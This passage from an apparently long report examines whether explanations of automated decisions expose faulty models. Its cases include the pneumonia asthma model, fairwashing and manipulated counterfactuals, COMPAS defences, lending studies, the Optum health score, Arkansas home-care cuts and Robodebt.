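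The fault in these networks is a learned shortcut rather than a wrong target, because every label in the training data followed the benefit's rules. The researchers propose writing dedicated test cases, much as software developers test one part of a program at a time. A similar test could expose a wrong target if the right answers came from outside the training data, for instance from nurses' assessments.

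Accurate explanations can also look strange when the model's target is sound, as with the overfitted model of German credit. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) examines counterfactuals that fall in isolated regions where the model approves, which may arise for combinations of facts that never occurred in its training data. The paper calls a counterfactual *justified* only if small steps lead from it to a real, correctly classified training case without changing the decision. The risk of an unjustified counterfactual was high on several datasets, and most of the methods tested didn't distinguish justified counterfactuals from unjustified ones.

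### Faults that explanations did expose

The best-known demonstration comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues chose training pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so that the classifier would learn to rely on the snow. It then labelled a husky as a wolf because there was snow in the picture. A single explanation could expose this shortcut because anyone can see that snow isn't part of a wolf.

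Explanations have also led researchers to faults that nobody planted, although somebody often has to find the right picture first. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues described a way to find such pictures. They produced heat maps for a large number of images and had a program group similar maps. In one group of maps for horse pictures, the brightest spot was in a corner, where a photographer's archive had printed a source tag. The classifier relied on the tag to recognise horses. This was also a shortcut, since the pictures were correctly labelled as horses. The heat map of a single tagged photograph would have shown the reliance on the tag, but a map of an untagged horse would not. Grouping the maps meant the researchers did not have to guess which photographs to examine.

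A fault in programs that played the video game Pong was harder to recognise. In 2024 Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined programs that had learned the game by trial and error, with points as their reward. The programs relied on the position of the opponent's paddle. That paddle follows the ball, so it is a good guide to where the ball is, but the shortcut fails when somebody hides the opponent or changes how it moves. The reward was right, because the aim of the game is to score points. An explanation of one move might have mentioned the opponent's paddle, but this would have seemed reasonable, since human players watch their opponents too. To recognise the fault, the researchers needed a readable account of the program's general strategy and a test with the opponent hidden.

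The pneumonia model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) is more relevant to refused applicants, because its fault was in the target. The model predicted which patients would die of pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. It added up separate effects, one for each fact about the patient and some for pairs of facts, and the researchers could inspect them all. They found that having asthma lowered the predicted risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

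The records were accurate, and the model had learned a real pattern in them. A model that predicted recorded deaths perfectly would still have rated asthma patients as safe to send home. The hospital needed to know how likely a patient was to die without intensive treatment, but the target variable was death after whatever treatment the patient had received. This is the same kind of specification error as with hours of care, because in both cases other people's help had changed the recorded outcome.

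A single explanation could have revealed this fault, because a patient who read "Your asthma lowered your risk", or her doctor, would probably have objected. But the explanation had to be for a patient with asthma and mention the asthma, and the reader had to know that asthma should raise the risk. The fault was easy to see because treatment had reversed the effect of asthma. If intensive care had been somewhat less successful, asthma might have raised the predicted risk by too little, as dementia did under the diagnosis rule, and the explanation would have looked normal.

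### Explanations designed to reassure

The explanations so far have been honest, but an organisation with something to hide can do more than choose which true reasons to give. Researchers have tested several ways in which explanations can disguise a model.

One way to disguise a faulty model is to explain a different one. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues started with an unfair model and looked for a short list of rules that reproduced most of its decisions while appearing to treat groups fairly. This is possible because many simple rule lists can imitate a complicated model about equally well but differ in how fair they look. An organisation can present the fairest-looking list and truthfully report that it agrees with the model in most cases, although the remaining cases may contain much of the unfairness.

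Another kind of disguise is possible because LIME runs the model on altered files that often look unlike real applications. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) cites earlier work in which a model exploited this difference, so that LIME's explanations of its racist decisions focused on innocuous features.

Counterfactuals can be manipulated in a subtler way. The usual search starts from the person's real file and makes small changes until none improves the result, so it can miss a better counterfactual elsewhere. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a dishonest developer can build a model that exploits this weakness. For each real file, the search ends at a counterfactual that requires large changes, but if somebody first alters the file very slightly, the search finds one that requires much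 smaller ones. In their illustration, the alteration adds half a year to a man's age.

The developer can then secretly give one group advice that requires smaller changes, while an auditor who runs the standard search finds nothing wrong. In one experiment, a model predicted violent crime in American communities. To get a better prediction, mostly Black communities needed a change with an average size of 35.7, and the others needed one of 35.3. After the slight alteration, the average for the other communities fell to 1.8. On German credit data, the hidden advice for men required changes roughly half as large as the official advice did. Accuracy changed little in most of the tests.

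Every counterfactual in this scheme is true, because the model would give the better result for that file, but it falsely implies that no easier route exists. Pooling letters wouldn't expose the problem either, since men and women would get official advice that was about equally demanding. An auditor would have to run extra searches from slightly different files to find the easier route. Slack and colleagues found that adding random noise to the search's starting point almost eliminated the hidden advantage, although the model they tested this on was also less accurate. Using fewer features or a smaller network also made the manipulation less effective.

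*Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) describes a more basic difficulty for people who deal with a remote service. A bouncer who turns a man away because of his race can blame the man's shoes. The man can't disprove this from his own experience, because there is always some harmless rule that would also have kept him out. He would need to see somebody with the same shoes go in. Similarly, someone who sends a file to a company's server and gets back a refusal with one reason can't verify that the reason is the real one. She could find a contradiction only by comparing at least two cases.

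All of these disguises hide a rule that would look bad if people saw it. The home-care office doesn't need a disguise because its honest letters already sound respectable, so a technique that guarantees honest explanations wouldn't change them.

### One defendant's reasons and everyone's

If contradictions appear only between cases, people should do better when they can compare explanations of different cases. Zhou and Joachims tested this with records of 6,172 people arrested in Florida. A commercial program called COMPAS had assessed each person's risk of reoffending. They set aside 1,235 people as test cases and compared four systems for dividing them into low and high risk. The original system used the COMPAS ratings. The "oracle" was always right about who reoffended in the next two years. The random system assigned ratings by chance, and the racist system ranked people by race.

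An imaginary official then had to defend each rating with a fact that the defendant could check. For example, the official might say that people with this charge and this number of earlier convictions reoffend significantly less often than average. A defence could use up to three details from the criminal record, but not race, age or sex. The official tried every combination of details and kept any that passed a standard statistical test. With so many attempts, some combinations pass by luck, and the defendant doesn't know how many the official tried.

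| System | Ratings the official could defend | Agreement across cases | Agreement if defences may mention race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 91.6% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Oracle | 91.7% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Racist | 88.3% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Random | 83.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A defendant who sees only her own case learns almost nothing. In more than two thirds of the test cases, the official could validly defend either a "low risk" or a "high risk" rating. If a defendant starts with a 5% suspicion that the system is the racist one and otherwise assumes that it is the oracle, her suspicion falls to about 4.8% when she receives a defence and rises to about 7% when the official can't find one.

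The third column applies when everyone can see all the cases. Each person's defence cites facts that also describe other people, and the column reports the average share of those people who got the same rating. The original system averaged only 67%, so its defences often contradicted each other. The oracle's defences did so just as often, because three facts are too few to summarise a complicated pattern. The racist system scored only slightly lower, at 62%, so an auditor examining a single system has no obvious threshold below which the score proves bad faith.

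A test that the auditors could run themselves did expose the racist system. When they allowed race into the defences, agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.92 for that system but barely changed for the others. As Zhou and Joachims point out, the test requires the case files and ratings but none of the official explanations. It also requires the auditors to think of race. Similarly, people comparing refusals from the home-care office would have to think to ask who had a daughter at home, and the office may not have recorded this.

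The official's defences cited real statistics about reoffending but didn't have to reflect how the system worked, so they weren't explanations in the usual sense and could support even random ratings. Another problem is that records of reoffending include only offences the authorities learned of, so they also reflect where the police look. An oracle that reproduced those records perfectly would share this bias, yet the official could defend it more often than any other system in the experiment, because the defendant checks each defence against the same records.

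### Putting the fault in the target

Most of the faults researchers built into these models were in the inputs or in what the model learned from them. The sky, the hospital tag and the neglected distance rule left the target variable unchanged. The swapped bird and dog labels did corrupt the target, but at random. The racist and random systems were also exceptions, because neither was designed to predict reoffending, but the test was whether an official could defend them, not whether an honest explanation would reveal the fault. The pneumonia model had a wrong target that arose naturally, and its researchers could see the whole model.

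*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from such experiments might not carry over to real decisions, and proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models. Images are a special case because people can see at a glance that a heat map is in the wrong place. People can't do this with a table of incomes and diagnoses, although Bilodeau and colleagues found that some attribution methods work better on tables than on images.

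A direct test could use the design of the hospital-visit experiment. Researchers could invent several thousand applicants for home care, give each a true level of need, and calculate the hours of care each would receive on top of relatives' help. They could then train two otherwise identical models, one on need and the other on hours, and give each volunteer honest letters from one model explaining its decisions. How often volunteers doubted each model would measure how much evidence the letters provide. Other volunteers could question the model themselves or read one sentence naming its target variable, so that the researchers could compare how useful each kind of information is.

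## Experiments and surveys with people

An explanation can contain a clue that its readers overlook. Researchers have tested how often this happens by showing people the output of a faulty model, with or without an explanation, and asking whether they trust it, think it fair or would follow it. The faults in these experiments were discrimination and mispredictions, so the results are only indirect evidence about models with the wrong objective, but they show what people look for in an explanation and what they miss.

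### A lender that marks down women's colleges

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge small loans with the help of a biased model. They assigned invented genders to the borrowers of about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper, so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. They trained one model on files that included gender and another on files that instead listed universities, some of them women's colleges. Gender is a forbidden input here, and university is a proxy feature for it.

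The 350 participants, recruited online for about $15 an hour, each judged twenty loan applicants in two rounds of ten. For each applicant, they saw a few facts and the model's prediction, then predicted for themselves whether the applicant would repay the loan on time. In each round the model approved three of the five men and two of the five women. With each case, 206 of the participants also saw a feature attribution, a bar chart of how much each fact counted for or against the applicant. The other 144 saw no explanations.

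Between the rounds, the researchers told everyone that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, well below the 80% threshold that American anti-discrimination rules use as a warning sign. About half of the people in the university groups also saw a chart showing how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The rest read only that systems can discriminate through proxies, with the example of postcodes standing in for race.

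After each round, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the system was fair across genders. They also ticked their reasons for disagreeing with the system, from a list that included unfairness. In the table, the rows for explanations compare people who had explanations with people who didn't, before any disclosure. The other rows compare the same people before and after a disclosure.

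| Biased input | What people received | Fairness rating | People citing unfairness | Women's approval rate divided by men's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | Explanations | −0.89 | +33 points | −0.13 |
| Gender | Disclosure of the bias, with or without explanations | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| University | Explanations | No clear change | No clear change | −0.10 |
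| University | Disclosure of the bias, no explanations | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| University | Disclosure of the bias and the college link, no explanations | −0.42 | +16 points | No clear change |
| University | Disclosure of the bias, with explanations | −0.43 | No clear change | +0.10 |
| University | Disclosure of the bias and the college link, with explanations | −0.66 | +22 points | +0.16 |

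People easily recognised a bar labelled "gender" as a problem, but those who saw a bar labelled with the name of a college were no more likely to think the model unfair than people who saw no explanation.

In both cases, though, explanations made people's own decisions less equal. People who saw gender in the chart were more likely to call the model unfair, but they were also more likely to follow it, and they approved 13 percentage points fewer women than people without charts did. People who saw university in the chart approved 7 points fewer women. Approvals of men hardly changed.

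The participants' written comments suggest why. Without charts, they judged colleges by their own impressions, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With charts, they had a respectable-sounding reason to repeat, and they wrote that applicants from women's colleges hadn't gone to a good college and that applicants from mixed ones had. Even after the disclosures, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

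Goyal and colleagues mention a similar result from Wang and colleagues (2023), who studied bids for rental housing. Explanations of a biased model led people to make more unfair decisions, and the effect lasted after people stopped seeing the predictions and explanations.

Explanations raised accuracy by 4 percentage points in the gender groups and 2 in the university groups. But the researchers had to estimate who would repay, and their estimates included the gap between men and women that they had built into the records. People who followed the biased model more closely therefore scored better, and a lender that judged the explanations by accuracy would have considered them a success.

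### Why the disclosures helped

People in the university groups who had charts could see the women's college and the weight against it. They didn't know that the model approved far fewer women, and many didn't know that the college admitted only women. Neither fact is in the applicant's file, so a more detailed explanation of her case wouldn't have included it. One participant who knew about the bias but hadn't seen the college chart suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college, but still couldn't tell from the bars whether the prediction was biased.

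The home-care office's letters have a similar gap, because what the applicant lacks is a fact about the office's records.

However, disclosure alone may not be enough. People who saw no charts and learned only that the model had failed a fairness test didn't clearly lower their ratings, even though the researchers had all but told them the model was unfair. A notice that the home-care model "predicts hours of care" would be an even subtler clue, since it doesn't describe a fault. It would help a reader who already knows why hours of care can differ from need, as the frail man's daughter does. Other readers might need the office to add that the logs leave out care by relatives.

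Everyone in the experiment received some disclosure before the second round, so part of the change in ratings could come from practice, or from the researchers having raised the subject of fairness. Neither would easily explain why people who also saw the college chart changed their ratings more. Every model was biased, so the experiment can't show how often the same disclosures would make people doubt a sound model.

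The disclosures mostly offset the harm that the charts had done to people's decisions. People who had both were no more even-handed than people who had neither, but they rated the university model 0.46 points less fair. The rating is the more relevant result for someone who wants a system reviewed, because she needs grounds to suspect the system rather than help with making lending decisions herself.

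### Four ways to explain a risk score

A forbidden input is easier to notice in some forms of explanation than in others. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, trained a model on Florida criminal records to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, using race, age, the seriousness of the charge and earlier convictions. They trained another version on records adjusted to reduce racial bias, which shrank the weight on being African American from 0.177 to −0.036. Each of 160 crowd workers saw six predictions from one version, all explained in the same style, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made each one.

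| Style | What the reader sees | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence | Plus and minus signs for the weight of every feature | The whole model |
| Demographic | For each category, such as an age group, the share of past defendants who had the predicted outcome | The whole model |
| Sensitivity | Changes to this defendant's file that would reverse the prediction, as in a counterfactual | One decision |
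| Case-based | The share of past defendants with identical facts who had the predicted outcome | One decision |

People rated the adjusted version fairer overall, although nobody saw both versions. This is mildly encouraging for applicants, who also see only one model.

The researchers also selected defendants whose prediction would flip if their race changed. Participants rated these predictions less fair than others, and the gap was wider with the two explanation styles that describe a single decision. It was widest with counterfactuals, which showed explicitly that a defendant of another race would have got a different result. Dodge and colleagues suggest using whole-model explanations to evaluate a model and decision-level ones to check individual cases. Their evidence for the second suggestion is stronger, because whole-model explanations mainly made people who already trusted such software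 more confident that it was fair.

In practice, only about one defendant in 44 would receive a counterfactual explanation that mentions race, even though the model used race to score all of them. In the test records, changing race flipped the prediction for 23 people and made no difference for 992. The researchers made sure that two of each participant's six cases came from those 23, a much higher share than in the records.

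The ratings also measure something other than detection, so they don't reliably show who noticed the fault. About a third of the participants thought it fair, or neither fair nor unfair, to use race in predicting crime. When a counterfactual showed them that race had decided a case, they didn't rate the prediction lower, because they had no objection to using race. Other participants gave low ratings for reasons unrelated to race, for instance because the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people.

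### Explanations that include past outcomes

A few of Dodge and colleagues' participants questioned the training records, and almost all of these few had seen demographic or case-based explanations. One thought the share of African Americans who didn't reoffend was too low and that the "data could have been biased." This participant also suspected that different laws in the past would have produced different percentages. That suspicion is close to doubting the target variable, because it concerns how the recorded outcomes came about.

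These two styles have an advantage over counterfactuals and feature attributions because they report what happened to people in the training data, and it is hard to report an outcome without naming it. A case-based letter from the home-care office might read, "Of 40 past clients with your age, diagnoses and household, 31 received fewer than four hours of care a week." The applicant would learn both the target variable and the source of the labels.

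The office could spoil this by describing the logged outcome as if it were what it is meant to measure, as in "Of 40 similar clients, 31 had a low level of need". Similarly, participants in Dodge and colleagues' study read about people who had "reoffended", although the records covered only detected offences.

Organisations also have a reason to avoid case-based explanations, since people tended to find them the least fair of the four styles. Some complained that these explanations revealed little about how the software worked. Others noticed that the past cases gave weak support for the prediction. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical past defendants had the outcome the software predicted.

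### When people can see the whole model

If explanations of single cases leave too much out, an organisation could show people the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this helps people catch the model's mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model, a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the price the model predicted. The predictions were the same across these conditions for almost every apartment.

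The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms the apartment had, and anyone could see this flaw in its weights. The researchers therefore included some unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting the price it would give a new apartment, so they did understand it. But in three of the four experiments they were worse at correcting it, staying closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who couldn't see the weights.

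The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment. In the final experiment, some participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved everyone's estimates, and people who saw the weights no longer did worse than those who didn't.

The third experiment also showed no such disadvantage. Its participants had priced all the apartments themselves before they learned about the model. An applicant is more like them, because she has an opinion about how much help she needs long before the letter arrives and could compare it with the letter. But the participants were looking for a wrong price, which has an obvious meaning, while the applicant would have to judge a score whose target variable she may not know.

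### A reassuring list of factors

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied what happens when an explanation leaves out the features people would object to. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use for bail decisions. The students overwhelmingly rejected race and gender, and most wanted previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts most of them wanted.

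The researchers then wrote three sets of rules that imitated this model, each agreeing with it on at least 97% of test cases. The sets that left out race and gender used other facts as proxies for them. Forty-one of the students saw either the model or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
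| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Imitation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Imitation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Imitation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so 9.1% is probably one person in eleven, and the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The gap between the versions with and without race and gender is too large to dismiss as chance. The reasons students gave were also mainly about whether those two features appeared.

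These rules described a whole model and were written to mislead, whereas a refused applicant typically gets a shorter and more honest explanation. The experiment is still informative about how people read explanations. The students checked the list for factors they had already decided were unacceptable, and most approved the model when they found none. The home-care office's honest letters would also pass this check.

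Six other students could ask for different explanations of the same model, such as one showing how it treated people of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group is tiny, but the result fits Huang and Grote's view that people should be able to choose their own questions. The students also knew what to ask about, since race is a familiar worry in criminal justice.

People may also stop asking questions too early because they think they already understand the model. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave SHAP explanations of individual cases to 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers, and observed how they came to understand the whole model. None of the participants were technical specialists. They became less confident in their understanding when the researchers examined it. Psychologists call this the illusion of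 explanatory depth, as when someone feels sure that she knows how a bicycle works until she has to draw the chain.

An applicant who reads one clear letter explaining a decision isn't tested on how well she understands the system. She may assume that the factors in the letter matter in the same way for everyone, and see no need to find out what the score predicts. A caseworker could check her understanding by asking her to guess how the office would treat a neighbour with different circumstances.

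### What people thought to question

Participants' comments give some idea of what they want to know about a system. In Dodge and colleagues' experiment, people wrote about whether the features were fair, how the software weighed them, which features were missing, and whether software should make such judgements at all. Some wanted more detail on a defendant's record, such as how long ago the last conviction was. Participants rarely asked about the data.

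The scenario contained a specification error that the researchers hadn't planned. Participants read that the software would help a judge decide on bail, but it predicted only whether the defendant would reoffend. A judge must also consider whether the defendant will flee, as Lakkaraju and Bastani explain. None of the themes that Dodge and colleagues found in the participants' comments concerns this omission, although individual participants may have noticed it.

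The researchers' questions directed participants' attention away from the objective, so the results don't show that people don't care about it. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked the law students which facts a model should use, but not what it should predict. After each round, Goyal and colleagues asked which feature might have led to bias and gave participants a list of features to tick. Someone who thought that late repayment was a poor measure of a borrower's reliability had no obvious way to say so. The researchers also didn't ask participants what they would want to know if the decision were about them, which is a different question from why they agreed with a prediction.

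The target variable also stayed the same within each of these comparisons. Dodge and colleagues changed the training records to reduce the effect of race, but both versions of their model predicted reoffending. Goyal and colleagues swapped gender for university, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues changed how much of the model people could see. Lakkaraju and Bastani changed only the description of the model. None of these studies tested whether people can tell from explanations that a model predicts the wrong thing.

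### Paid strangers and refused applicants

Nearly all the participants were judging someone else's case for a small payment. Dodge and colleagues paid $3 for a task that took 18 minutes on average, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid between $1 and $2.50. People in this position have little reason to challenge a plausible answer, whereas a woman who has lost her home care has a strong reason to challenge it and is likely to read her letter more than once.

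An applicant also knows facts about her own life that a stranger doesn't. A crowd worker who reads that she "lives with a relative" may picture a helpful son, but she knows that her son works nights and can't lift her. This should make her better at noticing that the system has overlooked her needs. It won't necessarily help her tell a wrong objective from a mistake in her file, since both would make her score seem too low.

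In other ways, a refused applicant is in a worse position than the participants in these studies. Goyal and colleagues' participants judged twenty applicants, so they could notice that men and women with the same occupation got different predictions, and one of them did. Participants in the apartment-price study practised on examples with the real prices before the test began. A refused applicant has no other applicants' predictions to compare with her own and no examples with known answers to practise on.

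An applicant who badly wants a different decision may find fault with a sensible explanation, so an experiment with real applicants would have to include a system that works properly as well as a faulty one.

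## How wrong objectives were found in deployed systems

Organisations have deployed systems with wrong objectives. Court records, inquiries and research papers document how people found the faults, usually from far more evidence than an explanation of one decision.

### A health score that predicted spending

American hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used products. The company Optum developed it, according to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020).

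The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Race wasn't an input. The stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, so spending was a proxy for need. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme.

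The researchers had the scores, bills, diagnoses and laboratory tests of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, and they compared patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The same comparison for spending showed almost no gap. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. Anyone who checked the program only against its own target would have passed it. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

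The researchers estimated in two ways how a better measure would change enrolment. First, they simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the marginal patients were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. People usually cite this figure, but the simulation used illnesses that the hospital could count only afterwards. For the second estimate, which is closer to what a hospital could do in practice, they trained new models on the same kinds of input and changed only the target variable. The model that predicted total costs selected a group that was 14.1% Black, and the model that predicted active chronic conditions selected one that was 26.7% Black.

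For a Black patient with five chronic conditions whose score fell just short, a truthful explanation might have listed few hospital stays, few visits to specialists and modest costs last year. In most patients, those are signs of fairly good health. The word "costs" might have made her wonder, as past visits might make an applicant to the home-care office wonder, but sicker people do tend to cost more, so she would have had no strong reason to object. She would have needed other patients' files to see that white patients with her score were typically healthier. She may not have received an explanation at all, since Obermeyer and colleagues describe no notice to patients whom the program passed over.

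The doctors knew their patients, and for anyone above the 55th percentile they also saw details from medical records and insurance claims. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the researchers' own test didn't distinguish the difference from chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. Nobody had asked the doctors to evaluate the program, but their detailed knowledge of individual patients evidently did little to offset its target.

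The researchers could identify the cause because they had the program's inputs, outputs and objective, as well as a separate measure of health. They remark that outsiders without the training data and the objective can only guess why a disparity arises. When they contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. A trial version that used the same inputs and training method but predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

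### The woman whose lawsuit found a software fault

The strongest case for individual challenges comes from Arkansas, where a lawsuit on behalf of one 90-year-old woman uncovered faults in a program that set home-care hours for about 8,000 people.

Until 2016, a nurse visited each person on Arkansas' care programme and decided how many hours of care the state would pay for. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a briefing for people on the programme, reports that an algorithm then took over this decision. A nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but the algorithm used the answers to sort people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours. State officials had chosen those numbers, and they admitted in court documents that they had lost the data behind them. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information* describes the algorithm as part of a move to an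 objective tool.

Ethel Jacobs had advanced dementia, couldn't leave her bed and ate through a tube. Her care hours fell from 46 a week to 35. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports that 47% of participants lost hours. When people asked why, nurses blamed the computer. Jacobs's condition hadn't improved, so she and her son had good reason to think something was wrong, but they couldn't tell what it was from the cut alone.

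Her lawyers sued, and the case went to a three-day trial in October 2016. One of the lawyers, Kevin De Liban, asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had invented the algorithms, to use Jacobs's assessment to sort her into a group himself. Fries's result differed from the software's, which had placed her in a less severe group than it should have.

The cause was that a contractor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. The contractor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which led to incorrect calculations for hundreds of people, mostly lowering their hours. Fries later reported to the state that the missing diabetes items had disadvantaged about 19% of people on the programme. He disputed that this was an error, since New York used the same version, and called the choice between versions marginal. The contractor's president acknowledged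 that the cerebral palsy coding was a mistake.

A comparison of two calculations for the same person, one by the inventor and one by the software, exposed the fault. It required the formula, the person's completed assessment, an expert, and a court that could make the state answer questions. The formula alone was not enough. It ran to 16 pages, and senior officials testified that they didn't understand it and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. The state's reasons did not reveal the fault either. Jacobs won because those reasons were inadequate, and the judge ordered the state to restore her hours unless it explained in writing the specific reasons for the change.

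Reading the formula did help De Liban find other oddities. For some people, a rating of three instead of four on a single question meant losing dozens of hours of care a month. An assessor had recorded that one person had no foot problems because the person's foot had been amputated. An explanation of either case could have alerted the person affected, in much the same way as the conflicts with intuition that Freiesleben and colleagues describe.

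But most of these faults were in the answers, the coding or the sorting. They were closer to data errors than to specification errors, because the software didn't do what its designers intended. The lawsuit didn't settle whether the hours assigned to each group were enough for the people in it, which was a separate question about the objective. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on her claims about notice but dismissed her claims that the state lacked ascertainable standards.

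The state's next notices are a useful test of better explanations. The state began sending people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment, and then resumed the cuts. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had gone from 56 hours a week to 32 under the algorithm. She got her hours back after the federal ruling and lost them again under the improved notices. During her appeal, the state quietly restored them, at about the time it discovered the coding error.

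Seven people then sued in a state court, alleging that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them. In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the algorithm because the state hadn't given the public adequate notice before introducing it. A legislative panel approved the algorithm three days later, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018).

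The legislature eventually told the state to drop the system. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the Legal Aid side, credits lawsuits, public meetings, organising among disabled people and pressure from journalists. The source is partisan, but its account fits the order of events, since both courts ruled on notice and neither decided how much care people needed. The replacement system, introduced in 2019, classified about 30% of participants as ineligible for any care. The state settled a further lawsuit by paying $460,000 and promising changes to prevent improper cuts, as Legal Aid of Arkansas reported in *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

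### Winning a case without changing the rule

Most individual appeals in Arkansas achieved much less. At one point before the federal ruling, De Liban counted 196 people who had appealed, of whom nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds. Appellants could show that a nurse had written down a wrong answer or that they needed more help than their hours allowed, but they had no practical way to show that the software had left out diabetes.

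Idaho's officials were more secretive. Around 2011 the state adopted a formula to set budgets for people with developmental disabilities, and some budgets fell by as much as 42%. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016) mentions that the state must give an individualised explanation when it refuses a plan for services. An earlier ruling by the same court reproduces part of the budget notice, in which the department told people it had calculated their budget from an inventory of their needs. The notice identified a sensible input, but the state withheld the formula as a trade secret. The Markup quotes a lawyer who said appeal officials felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula's results.

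The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) learned only during litigation that the state had thrown away most of the data it had gathered to build the formula, because the data were so flawed, and had used the rest. An accurate explanation of one person's budget would have described how the formula treated that person's answers, but would not have needed to mention the discarded records.

Australia's Robodebt scheme gave people a figure they could dispute. From 2016, the government used an automated system to look for overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. If someone's total didn't match the income they had reported, the department wrote to ask them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If they didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the system could spread their annual pay evenly across the year and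 calculate a debt.

Suppose a student earned $26,000 in six months of full-time work and claimed benefits for the other six months, when she earned nothing. Averaging her earnings over the year would give her $1,000 in every fortnight, including the thirteen when she claimed benefits. She would appear to have hidden $13,000 from the benefits office, although every report she made was true.

The early letters mentioned the mismatch in income but didn't clearly explain the averaging or warn that it could produce a false debt. Someone who still had her payslips could show that her own figure was wrong, but she also needed to know about the averaging to see that the same would happen to anyone with irregular work. Like the British Universal Credit example, this was a fault in how a system computed an input, so it isn't strictly a specification error. But the rule applied to everyone, and correcting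 one person's income left it in place.

In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, decided in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. His decisions weren't published, and the department neither appealed them nor stopped using the method. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized. Recalculating her debt from her actual pay had reduced it to almost nothing. A royal commission later found that in 2014, before the scheme began, officials had received legal advice that cast doubt on the method.

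Amato's case shows that one person can get a rule overturned. Her lawyers knew how the department calculated debts and found the fault by comparing that method with the wording of benefits law, not by inferring it from her letter. An applicant to the home-care office would have no such outside standard.

### Objections to a published aim

When an organisation announces its objective, people don't need to infer it from their own results. In England, the government cancelled school exams in spring 2020 because of the pandemic. The education secretary publicly directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years.

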